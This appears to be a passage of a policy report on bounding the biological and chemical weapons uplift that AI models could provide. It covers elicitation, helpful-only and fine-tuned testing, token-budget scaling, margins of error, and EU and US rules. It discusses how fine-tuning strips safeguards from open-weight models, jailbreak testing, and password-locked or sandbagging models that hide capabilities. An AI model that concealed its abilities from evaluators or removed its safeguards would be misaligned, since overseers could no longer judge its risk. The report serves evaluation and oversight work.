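A trial can also make a model look safer than it is. If the model refuses some participants, the trial measures a mixture of people who got help and people who in effect had only the internet. Suppose a share *c* of people succeed without the model, a share *t* would succeed with a model that always answers, and refusals leave a share *r* of the model group no better off than the internet group. The model group's success rate will then be

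measured rate = *c* + (1 − *r*) × (*t* − *c*)

If 10% of people would succeed without the model and 40% with its full help, but refusals prevent 75% of those using it from getting any help, the measured success rate is 17.5%. The fourfold effect shrinks to less than twofold. A trial with 75 people in each group would almost always detect the fourfold effect, but would detect the smaller one only about 40% of the time. An evaluator might therefore report no significant uplift for a model that could have quadrupled the success rate.

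Old models create a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier trials includes one from the research organisation RAND, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks. It used models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant benefit. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3, including a helpful-only version, with 30 experts and also found no significant uplift, so refusals can't fully explain that result. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 produced an uplift of 2.53 times in a controlled trial, though with only eight to ten people in each condition. The trials differ in their tasks and measures, so they don't form a clear trend, but they show why a null result from one generation of models can't be assumed to hold for the next.

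The laboratory trial is now in the same position. Its participants started with models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in the final weeks. Newer models may make fewer of the specific errors that held participants back, and people have had more practice using AI models. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it placed the model below its threshold for novel weapons. That judgement concerns better-equipped people than the novices in the trial, so the two findings don't conflict.

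### What each kind of evidence can establish

A high benchmark score shows only that the model can give a particular kind of answer. An attacker may already have that answer, may not know how to ask for it, or may fail for some other reason. A low score after thorough elicitation, like gpt-oss's on laboratory troubleshooting, is good evidence that an attacker couldn't get that kind of help from the model either.

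A trial measures the effect directly, so a clear positive result is strong evidence that the help is real. However, it measures the effect only for the people, model and tasks in the trial. A null result is still compatible with an effect as large as its upper limit, which in the laboratory trial was about 2.6 times for a typical task. It also describes average participants, while a weapons project might depend on one unusually able person. If none of 75 people in a group succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 4%, since at that rate a group of 75 would have no successes about one time in twenty.

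Trials are also slow. The laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks and finished in August 2025, but the results didn't come out until the following February. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. A developer deciding whether to release a new model will usually have current test scores and expert opinions, but only older trials to show how much practical help such scores translate into.

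## How can an evaluator put an upper bound on what a deployed model could provide?

A correct answer to a hard question shows that the model can produce it, but a failure shows only that this attempt didn't work, because a better prompt or another week of training might have produced the answer. Tests are therefore much better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, making this point to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. It also cites Anthropic's warning that month that the company might soon be unable to clearly rule out its next capability threshold with current methods.

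Nobody can try every prompt and every kind of training, so an upper bound depends on an argument as well as a test score. The evaluator has to show that the testers had at least the attacker's advantages, then add a margin for methods the testers didn't try. The result estimates the model's capability ceiling, the most it could provide to an actor with a given level of access, skill and money.

### Standing in for the attacker

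*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes how a developer can replace the unknown attacker with a team that is at least as dangerous, and measure what that team can get out of the model. Whether the bound holds then depends on how the team's labour and skill compare with the attacker's. For example, 100 full-time contractors hired by the developer probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors have the same access as a lone terrorist and still fail, the terrorist will probably fail too.

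The comparison goes out of date as methods improve. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can periodically repeat the test with the latest methods and tighten access if the scores rise, so the bound needs to hold only until the next test. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict access in response to a higher score. To set a lasting bound by testing alone, the developer would need a team as capable as everyone who will ever work on the model, and Redwood Research thinks no developer could assemble a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community. A bound for an open-weight model therefore has to include a forecast of how much methods will improve.

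The bound also depends on the choice of test. A low score supports a bound if the test covers an easier part of the real task, since a model that can't do the easier part presumably can't do the whole task. This limits only what the model adds, because the attacker might get the easier part from somewhere else. For example, a model that is bad at laboratory troubleshooting can't provide much help with it, but the model might still help with planning, and a colleague or a video might supply the rest.

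### Naming the attacker

An evaluator has to decide who the attacker is before trying to match the attacker's advantages. Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. The taxonomy is a master's project that no journal has reviewed, and nobody seems to have tested whether two evaluators would rate the same attacker alike. Its main value is that evaluators who use it have to specify details that developers often leave out.

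Money is the easiest attribute to check against history. Zhang divides it into five levels, with boundaries at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million. According to a study that Zhang cites, nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars on its chemical weapons programme. The attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss has a seven-figure budget, which falls between these amounts. A bound for that attacker covers most known plots by a wide margin, but it doesn't cover a group with Aum Shinrikyo's money.

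Historical costs can mislead for an open-weight model, because a terrorist with $1,000 can download a version that a richer group has retrained. The evaluator should therefore base the budget on the richest group likely to retrain and share the model.

The time an attacker has is harder to reproduce in a test. In the American terrorism cases with usable dates, the middle half of attackers spent between about 20 and 95 days planning. Anthropic gave its teams of biologists 16 hours. Attackers don't spend every hour of those days working, but a determined one could clearly spend much longer with a model than those teams did. Zhang suggests giving testers time to learn the set-up before the clock starts and supplying any intermediate steps that the imagined attacker would already know, both of which make a short test more like a longer project.

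In one of Zhang's examples, a single attribute changes what an evaluator would test. The example describes a graduate researcher in microbiology who acts alone and has little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots. That should put the researcher at the lowest level of AI skill, but Zhang rates them one level higher, as someone who can run a model on their own equipment. An evaluator who followed the description would test jailbreaks on a public service, but following the rating would mean also considering open-weight models that someone else had already retrained.

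Few developers are even this specific. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' safety policies as of April 2026. For CBRN risks, Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert" and Google DeepMind's to "low to medium resourced actors". The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release open-weight models, have published very little on the subject. Magic, a small AI company, gave the most exact description, but for cyber attacks. Its imagined attacker had an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science, three months and $1 million of computing.

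Vague descriptions of the attacker leave evaluators to make important choices without guidance. For example, "low to medium resourced" doesn't specify whether a model should get five attempts at a task or 100. Zhang recommends writing the attacker profile down before running any tests, as medical researchers do with their plans for analysing a trial. Otherwise an evaluator who gets a worrying score can decide afterwards that the attacker would have had less time or money.

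### Naming the access

An attacker can get very different help from the same model depending on their access to it. The table lists four kinds of access and the appropriate test for each.

| Access | What the attacker can do | What to test | What might still stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered public service | Write prompts, supply documents, connect tools | Helpful-only version without filters, with good tools | Refusals, filters and bans |
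| Service with customer fine-tuning | Also retrain the model through the provider | The same, plus any training the service allows | Checks on the training data and the retrained model |
| Vetted access | Use the model with fewer refusals and filters | Helpful-only version, with testers as expert as the vetted users | Identity checks and monitoring |
| Released or stolen weights | Retrain freely and run the model unobserved | Refusals removed, specialist training and the best available tools | Only their own limits of skill, data and money |

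Testing a helpful-only version makes sense even when the model is deployed as an ordinary public service. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) point out that it is hard to bound what clever prompts and tools might achieve, especially when many users are trying different approaches. A helpful-only version gives testers an advantage that most of those users lack, which compensates for the testers' smaller numbers. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving outside evaluators at least a helpful-only version with filters off, and ideally the ability to fine-tune the model.

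When only vetted users have access to a model, the danger is that a malicious person gets in, perhaps by stealing an account or working at an approved laboratory. That person may know much more biology than the novices many tests are designed around. The evaluator should therefore use expert testers, even if the developer's threshold concerns novices.

Fine-tuning through a provider's interface is weaker than fine-tuning with the weights. When METR tried to measure the effects of elicitation on GPT-4, OpenAI's interface allowed only supervised fine-tuning, and METR (2024) thought that full access to the weights might have produced substantially better results. A test through the interface can give a reasonable bound on what a customer could get from the model, but not on what someone who stole the weights could get.

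Attackers can also combine models. Researchers reported in January 2026 that a safeguarded model's permitted outputs can improve another model's skill at hazardous tasks.

### Matching the elicitation

Once the evaluator has specified the attacker and their access to the model, the elicitation should be at least as good as that attacker could manage. METR's guidelines describe how to do this without trying every elicitation method, by dividing a model's failures into three kinds and treating each differently.

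Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. METR puts refusals in this group, along with software bugs, badly formatted answers and giving up early. The evaluator should fix these and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. OpenAI does the latter when it counts Astra's refusals as correct answers. This gives a valid upper bound, but rerunning the task gives a tighter one.

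"Real" failures have no obvious fix. The model may lack knowledge of the subject or reason badly about a difficult concept. The evaluator should make an honest attempt to reduce these failures with training or better tools, and accept those that remain. Trade-offs fall between real and spurious failures, because fixing them helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens before it finishes. The evaluator can either treat a trade-off as spurious or try to train it away.

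The evaluator does all this work on separate practice tasks and uses the real test only at the end, to avoid tuning the model to the test. METR suggests continuing until no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has dealt with at least the five most important causes of failure. The evaluator then reads every attempt on the real test that scored below full marks and records why it failed.

At the end, the evaluator signs a statement that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Another team can check this later by trying to beat the score. This seems a sensible standard because someone else can prove the statement wrong, unlike a vague promise to have tried hard.

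METR also lists warning signs of poor elicitation. Elicitation has probably been inadequate if a model fails easy tasks or follows instructions less reliably than its predecessor. A score also should not fall when the evaluator discards or repeats faulty attempts. In METR's work on GPT-4, two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest program using the same model. An evaluator who used one of those two programs would have underestimated the model without making any obvious mistake.

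The evaluator can also test the whole elicitation procedure. METR suggests applying it to a model whose ability is already known, or to a password-locked model of the kind Greenblatt and colleagues built. If the procedure can't recover a skill the evaluator knows is there, a low score on a new model is much weaker evidence that the new model lacks the skill.

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tells its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test material out of the training data. They also report methods that failed. A record of ten serious methods that added nothing is much better evidence of an upper bound than a single low score.

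METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them when it published them. It wrote them with autonomous computer work in mind. Its companion protocol excludes models that are dangerous only because they give people technical advice, which is the main concern in biology and chemistry. But the division of failures doesn't depend on the subject, and METR expects the elicitation advice to carry over to other areas. Practice tasks are harder to supply in biology. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, but they cover only 52 procedures, so an evaluator who set half the procedures aside for practice would have 26 left for the test.

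### Plotting score against effort

A single score can't show whether more work would have raised it. The evaluator can get some idea by repeating the test with increasing amounts of effort, such as more attempts, training steps, hours of expert time or tokens, and plotting the results. If the curve flattens, further effort of the same kind will probably raise the score little. If the curve is still rising at the evaluator's limit, the highest score so far is only a lower bound.

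Recent cyber tests show how much performance can improve with a larger token budget. AISI found that the model solved about 8% of the tasks in one test suite only when it could use 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed as many as 50 million. On a set of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance by about 25%. AISI and the company Irregular conclude in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, the model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

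In early 2024, by contrast, METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens, a budget at least ten times what an efficient solution needed. Newer models can use budgets many times larger, probably because they stay on task for longer. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a budget that was generous for one generation of models will be enough for the next.

A flat curve is also evidence only about the kind of effort it plots. Majority voting left gpt-oss's score on tacit knowledge unchanged, but more training data might still have raised it. An evaluator should plot a separate curve for each resource the attacker could buy, or at least for those that have raised scores before.

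If the score is still rising with compute when the evaluator stops, the evaluator can extend the curve to the attacker's compute budget. Suppose the score rises by four points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the attacker can use 100 times as much as the evaluator did. That is two more tenfold increases, which would add eight points. The estimate is rough, since the curve might flatten or a new ability might appear, but it is better than assuming the attacker will use no more compute than the evaluator.

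These figures come from cyber and software tasks, where a model can often check its own work, so extra tokens may help less in biology. But Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 improved on the RNA task when it had more time, more tokens and earlier reports to learn from, which suggests that evaluators shouldn't assume performance will plateau in biology either.

### How much error to allow

Even a perfectly elicited model would get a slightly different score on a different set of questions. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

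margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

A test on which a model scores 57% needs about 380 questions for a margin of error of five percentage points. The margin would be about nine points with the 108 questions of ProtocolQA and about 13 with the 52 questions that OpenAI uses from TroubleshootingBench. Several of the best biology tests are therefore too small to establish that a model is just below a threshold. Repeating questions reduces the error caused by the model's inconsistency, which METR found can be large, but it can't make up for having few questions.

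METR's (2024) protocol has a rule for developers who want to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold. If the confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer must either rerun all the tasks until the interval excludes it or treat the model as above the threshold. The developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, so an inconclusive test doesn't count as a pass.

The rule needs a correction because an evaluator who keeps testing until the result is favourable will sometimes succeed by luck. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, each fresh test has about a 2.5% chance of producing an interval entirely below it. In ten separate tests, the chance of at least one such result is about 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰). METR therefore asks for an adjustment when the evaluator stops early.

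### A margin for methods nobody has tried

Estimating how much future prompts, tools and training methods will add to an existing model's capabilities is much harder than calculating statistical error.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains. It reviews techniques that improve a finished model, such as giving it tools, prompting it better or choosing the best of several answers. For each technique, it estimates the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the original training compute would have had to increase to produce the same improvement. For example, if every tenfold increase in training compute adds ten points to a score, a tool that adds seven points has a compute-equivalent gain of about five (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

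Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. In the invented example, gains of that size would mean a margin of between 7 and 13 points. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For gpt-oss, whose training compute cost very roughly $4.2 million, 1% would be about $42,000, far below the budget that OpenAI assumed.

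An evaluator shouldn't simply add these gains to a current score. Davidson and colleagues reviewed existing techniques without running new experiments, and developers now build many of those techniques into their models. If a model already used tools and long reasoning during the test, adding a margin for them would count the same gain twice.

In early 2024, METR measured gains in GPT-4's performance on 195 general tasks. OpenAI's post-training had raised the model's score by 26 percentage points, about as much as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions. Together these raised the score by another eight percentage points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently.

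That suggests a fairly small margin might be enough after serious elicitation. But METR cautions that developers have already optimised their models for ordinary useful work, so more easy improvements may remain in the dangerous skills that they have neglected or trained against. This concern applies strongly to weapons-related biology. The eight points also come from a model that is now very old. An evaluator today could get a more relevant figure by applying this year's methods to last year's model and measuring how far its score rises above the developer's original result.

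AISI suggests that elicitation can also be used to forecast what later models will do. If a model can do a task only with elaborate support, a later model may well do it without any. A developer can then prepare stronger safeguards before the next release, even if the current model is below the threshold.

### Fixing the threshold first

A threshold is of little use if the evaluator chooses it after seeing the score. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers translate each capability threshold into a test score beforehand, at least while they defend a release by claiming that the model lacks the capability. The post says that this is hard.

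Under METR's protocol, a developer setting the score has to decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, how likely a model with a given score is to cause one, and how much to add for later improvements. METR gives the example of tolerating a 1% risk over an AI laboratory's whole lifetime, which might leave less than 0.1% for the next few increases in scale. It doesn't claim to know which scores correspond to those probabilities. The conversion is especially uncertain in biology, because test scores are only weakly connected to what people achieve in a laboratory.

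Given that uncertainty, METR recommends a cautious initial threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer should pause and run better tests, but not necessarily adopt expensive safeguards against a risk that may not exist. A developer under commercial pressure could replace a test its model failed with one the model would pass, so METR recommends that independent experts, and where possible the public, examine the new test.

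### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer plans to release a model's weights. Before testing, the developer sets a threshold of 60% on a long-form biology test and specifies an attacker with a seven-figure budget. The model scores 0% as released because it refuses every question. A helpful-only version scores 44%. Specialist training in biology raises the score to 52%, and adding a browser and other tools raises it to 57%. The margin of error is plus or minus five points.

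The developer's first test gave a score of zero, but its best score is 57%, with an interval from 52% to 62%, so it can't rule out that the model reaches the 60% threshold. By METR's rule, the developer has to treat the model as above 60% or collect more evidence. A test with about 1,050 questions would cut the margin of error to three points. If the score stayed at 57%, the top of the interval would then be 60%, leaving no room for methods that people discover after the release.

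A general safety margin wouldn't have made up for weak elicitation. If the developer had stopped at the helpful-only score of 44%, then added five points for statistical error and METR's eight points for later methods, it would have reached 57% and concluded that the model was safely below the threshold. But specialist training and tools together added 13 points, more than the eight allowed for later methods.

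The same model might pass if the developer kept the weights and offered only a filtered service. Customers couldn't give it specialist training, so the relevant test is of the helpful-only version with tools. The developer hasn't run that test, but if tools added the same five points without the training, the score would be 49% and the top of the interval 54%. Adding eight points for later methods would take the top to 62%, still over the threshold, while adding four would take it to 58%, which is under. A smaller margin is easier to defend for a closed model, because the developer can repeat the test in a few months and restrict the service if the score has risen. With released weights, the margin has to be large enough for as long as anyone might use the model.

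### Marginal and absolute risk

A developer can also compare its model with what attackers already have. This comparison assesses marginal risk, the extra risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and tools, rather than absolute risk, the total risk the model poses by itself. A model could have very high absolute risk but almost no marginal risk if an equally capable one is already free to download.

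Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, on the grounds that there is no meaningful way to intervene once the weights are out. That reasoning is only partly convincing. If nobody can withdraw a rival's weights either, blocking gpt-oss would not have removed the capability that the rival's model already gives attackers. But the inability to withdraw a model is also a reason to worry about its absolute risk, because any mistake in releasing it is permanent.

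Judging each release by its marginal risk alone would also allow the series of small steps that Wallace and colleagues warn about. In a hypothetical example, the best open-weight model scores 44% on a test, and developers allow any release that scores no more than three points above the best available model. If each new model scores two points higher than the last, the best model scores 60% after eight releases, which is the threshold in the earlier example. Every developer has followed the rule, but none has decided to accept the full 16-point increase.

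An absolute threshold prevents this, as long as developers apply it regardless of what their rivals have released. Below that level, the marginal comparison is still useful because it shows whether holding a model back would deprive attackers of anything. The comparison also needs a common starting point. Zhang notes that two laboratories can appear to measure the same marginal risk while assuming different attackers. One may compare its model with a search engine used by a novice, and the other with a retrained open-weight model used by an expert, in which case their results can't be compared.

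### Do worst-case bounds exaggerate the risk?

Critics of worst-case testing can object that it assumes too much at every step. Suppose that one potential attacker in ten has the technical skill that a test assumes, one in ten has the money, and one in ten can obtain the specialist data. If these were independent, only one in a thousand would have all three. The evaluator then takes the top of the confidence interval and adds a further margin. A developer who relied on the resulting upper bound alone might withhold a model that could help thousands of biologists, in order to stop an attacker who may not exist. Withholding an open-weight model would also lose the benefits of letting independent researchers study and adapt it.

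The objection is good when an evaluator adds cautious assumptions without saying so. The one-in-a-thousand figure is probably too low, because a group with money can hire skilled people and buy data, but the general point is still right. METR shares some of this concern, and designed its protocol to avoid excessive caution and to let a small team complete it in about a month with a few million dollars. Reporting a separate score for each kind of attacker also helps, because readers can then see how much the upper bound depends on the least likely attacker.

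Worst-case testing can also support a release. It helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights of gpt-oss, and a refusal rate alone would have been much weaker grounds for doing so.

The main reply is that the upper bound is one input to a decision. It shows how much harm the safeguards may have to prevent, and the developer then needs separate evidence on how well they work. OpenAI treated Astra as High but still released it, with stronger safeguards. If the upper bound had been low, weaker safeguards might have been enough.

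An attacker can try more than once, so the developer should not combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying a 60% ceiling by a 4% filter failure rate and reporting a risk of 2.4%. If a filter stops 96% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 25 attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Bans and monitoring reduce that chance, so the developer needs to know how many attempts a user can make before anyone notices. The safeguard tests should also assume the same attacker as the ceiling test.

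This reply is much stronger for closed models than for open ones. The developer of a closed model can weigh a high ceiling against its filters, identity checks and power to cut off access. Someone who downloads the weights can avoid all of these. The developer of an open-weight model can still point out that few attackers have the necessary skill and money, or that similar models are already available, but it cannot control whether either remains true after release.

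## Who is required to test the ceiling, and who does it?

California requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and New York will do the same from January 2027, but both states let developers choose the tests. The European Union has a much more detailed standard that covers fine-tuning and versions of a model without safeguards, but signing it is voluntary.

### The European code

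The European standard is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the code to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act is binding, but companies can show that they comply without following the code, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start demanding information, access to models and recalls on August 2, 2026.

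The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has it. The experts who led the drafting assumed that five to 15 companies would have such models, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

Companies that sign must assess CBRN risk for every such model, using state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the chance of underestimating the model or missing sandbagging. The chapter lists fine-tuning as one example of a suitable method, alongside better prompts, tools and more computing time. It firmly requires testers to at least match what the relevant attackers could do to elicit the model's abilities, and to match the tools the model will have in ordinary use.

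For an open-weight model, this seems to require fine-tuning, because any skilled attacker could do it. For a filtered service whose likely attackers are novices, a company could reasonably argue that prompting a helpful-only version well is enough. But the company also writes the scenarios that define the attacker, so a company that assumes a weak attacker needs only weak elicitation. The code therefore doesn't fix the vagueness that Zhang found in many companies' descriptions of attackers.

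It does deal directly with refusals. It requires that testers have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists", and enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that lower the scores. A company that never builds a helpful-only version could rely on the words "if it exists", but would still have to deal with the refusals in some other way.

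The company then has to compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when fully elicited. Dombrowski and colleagues calculated the safety gap from roughly the same two measurements. The company also has to add a safety margin for uncertainties, including weak elicitation. Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one the company can already treat as safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

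### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon and so contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

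These disclosure rules don't mention elicitation, helpful-only models or an attacker's resources. Fine-tuning appears in the definition of a frontier model, where its computing power counts towards a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer could therefore meet the disclosure rules by testing only the refusal-trained model and accurately reporting a low score. If it presented that score as proof that the model lacked the knowledge, it might break the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

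The duty to comply with the published framework may matter more. A developer that includes helpful-only testing in its framework is legally required to carry it out, and can face civil penalties if it doesn't. But a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, which gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer can also drop a commitment if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

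New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses most of California's wording, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, rather than how it "approaches" each one, as in California. A regulator might use this wording to demand more information about elicitation, although elicitation isn't on the list of topics. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers that have to publish a framework.

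| Rules | Binding? | Fine-tuning as a test | Tests without safeguards | Whose resources testers must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | No, though the AI Act is | An example of a suitable method | Access to the version with the fewest safeguards | Attackers in the company's own scenarios |
| California disclosure rules | Yes | No mention | No mention | Nobody's |
| New York disclosure rules | From January 1, 2027 | No mention | No mention | Nobody's |

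The US federal government has relied on voluntary guidance. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that no enforceable federal framework specifically covered open-weight models in July 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a general framework for managing AI risks, but it was voluntary. NIST's guidance on the misuse of dual-use models is also voluntary.

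### Models below the thresholds

The European and state rules all use training compute to decide which models they cover, and this can exclude models that need a worst-case test. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is about 40% of its top speed at a common precision, the total was

2.1 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

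That is less than a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of the threshold in the two states. OpenAI's worst-case study therefore probably went beyond what any of these rules would have required for that model.

California's legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The European drafters worry that their threshold will cover too many models within a few years, perhaps hundreds, and suggest that the Commission explore thresholds based partly on capability. Such thresholds would fit CBRN risk better than a count of operations, but someone would have to elicit a model's capability before anyone knew whether the rules applied to it. A cheap first test on a helpful-only version, with a low threshold for further work, might be enough.

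### The companies' own policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is much closer to the European standard than either state law is, because it covers refusals, the attacker's access and, for open-weight releases, fine-tuning. The thresholds in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework imply testing without refusals, but the framework's vague description of the attacker leaves much of the testers' budget unspecified.

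Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends a safety case that covers theft of the model's parameters. A convincing safety case would need evidence about fine-tuning or a strong argument that theft is very unlikely.

These policies are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. But a company that uses its policy as the framework California requires could break the law by not following it. A breach could be hard to detect. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has no helpful-only scores for the High threshold, and a reader can't tell whether OpenAI skipped those tests or ran them and left out the results.

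### What developers publish

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 report from FAR.AI, examined whether developers published results from before they applied safeguards, after, or both. OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and had not published results with safeguards. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

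The report includes an experiment showing why readers need both. The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with WMDP's harmless chemistry questions. They then rewrote those questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. Using the same underlying questions for both rates avoids one weakness of the later safety-gap measure, which took the two rates from different question sets.

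OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on the knowledge test, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. By Dombrowski and colleagues' formula, GPT-4o's effective dangerous capability was at least three times o1's. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of requests but scored only 45% for knowledge, so the loss of its safeguards would have mattered less than the loss of o1's.

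The leading closed developers still publish uneven accounts of their elicitation methods, as the system cards for Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 show. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published methods with the European elicitation standard. For example, it credits Anthropic with allowing flexible token limits in cyber tests and up to five attempts in some CBRN tests.

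Open-weight developers at first reported less about their testing. Meta stated that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do with Llama 3.1, but did not explain how it had checked. Alibaba published only basic results with safeguards for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

The evidence since then suggests limited progress:

- **Meta** released Llama 4 in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which includes no commitment to publish one, as Özcan and colleagues point out. The 98% refusal rate that it claimed for Muse Spark in April 2026 describes the model with its safeguards on.
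- **DeepSeek** had still published very little about the attackers it considers by April 2026, when Zhang compared companies' policies.
- **Mistral**, a French company, had published only a framework for filtering users' inputs by mid-2025, with no further capability testing. It had reportedly committed to the European code, which would require much more of any model with systemic risk.
- **Moonshot's** Kimi K3 has had a joint government assessment only for cyber attacks, and its published biology score comes from Agarwal's independent audit.

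Outsiders can supply some of what developers leave out. SecureBio measured refusals in 52 models without needing the developers to publish anything. But outsiders can't remove a closed model's safeguards without its developer's help, so if the developer doesn't publish results with the safeguards removed, usually no one else can. Once an open-weight model is released, outsiders can run both tests themselves.

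### Why the test without safeguards decides an open release

A test with safeguards on shows the developer of a closed model what most customers will get, but for an open-weight model it covers only users who leave the safeguards in place. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that anyone can trivially disable filters supplied alongside the weights. Current methods of training a model to resist tampering do little better, since a few minutes of fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can undo them.

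The institute therefore calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". Its researchers rank filtering the training data and auditing with full access to the model as the two most important ways to manage the risk, though they describe these rankings as best guesses. An auditor who can only send prompts can't measure what happens when someone modifies the model, which an open-weight release allows.

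Licences are a poor substitute for such a test. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's models, which the Chinese military allegedly used despite a licence that prohibited it. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose, and standard evaluations often miss the change. Developers should therefore expect versions without working refusals to circulate even if no attacker makes one.

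The timing of the test matters because a developer cannot recall weights once it has released them. It can still stop offering the download, which slows the spread, or release a safer replacement. A better option is to launch the model as a hosted service first and test it before releasing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service first, but planned to release the weights within 11 days, only seven of them working days. European Commission guidance in the code treats 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Testers would have had to start well before the launch to finish a thorough biology test before the weights were released.

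### The case for openness

Open weights also make much of the research on elicitation possible. Dombrowski and colleagues could measure the safety gap across two families of models because Meta and Alibaba had released the weights. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could scrutinize them in the same way, and anyone with enough money could try to repeat OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for Claude without the company's permission. UK AI Security Institute researchers add that open models make the market less concentrated and let many more people look for faults.

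The economic benefits are probably large but hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They also cite an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. They acknowledge that these figures cover much more than advanced open-weight models, for which direct evidence is scarce.

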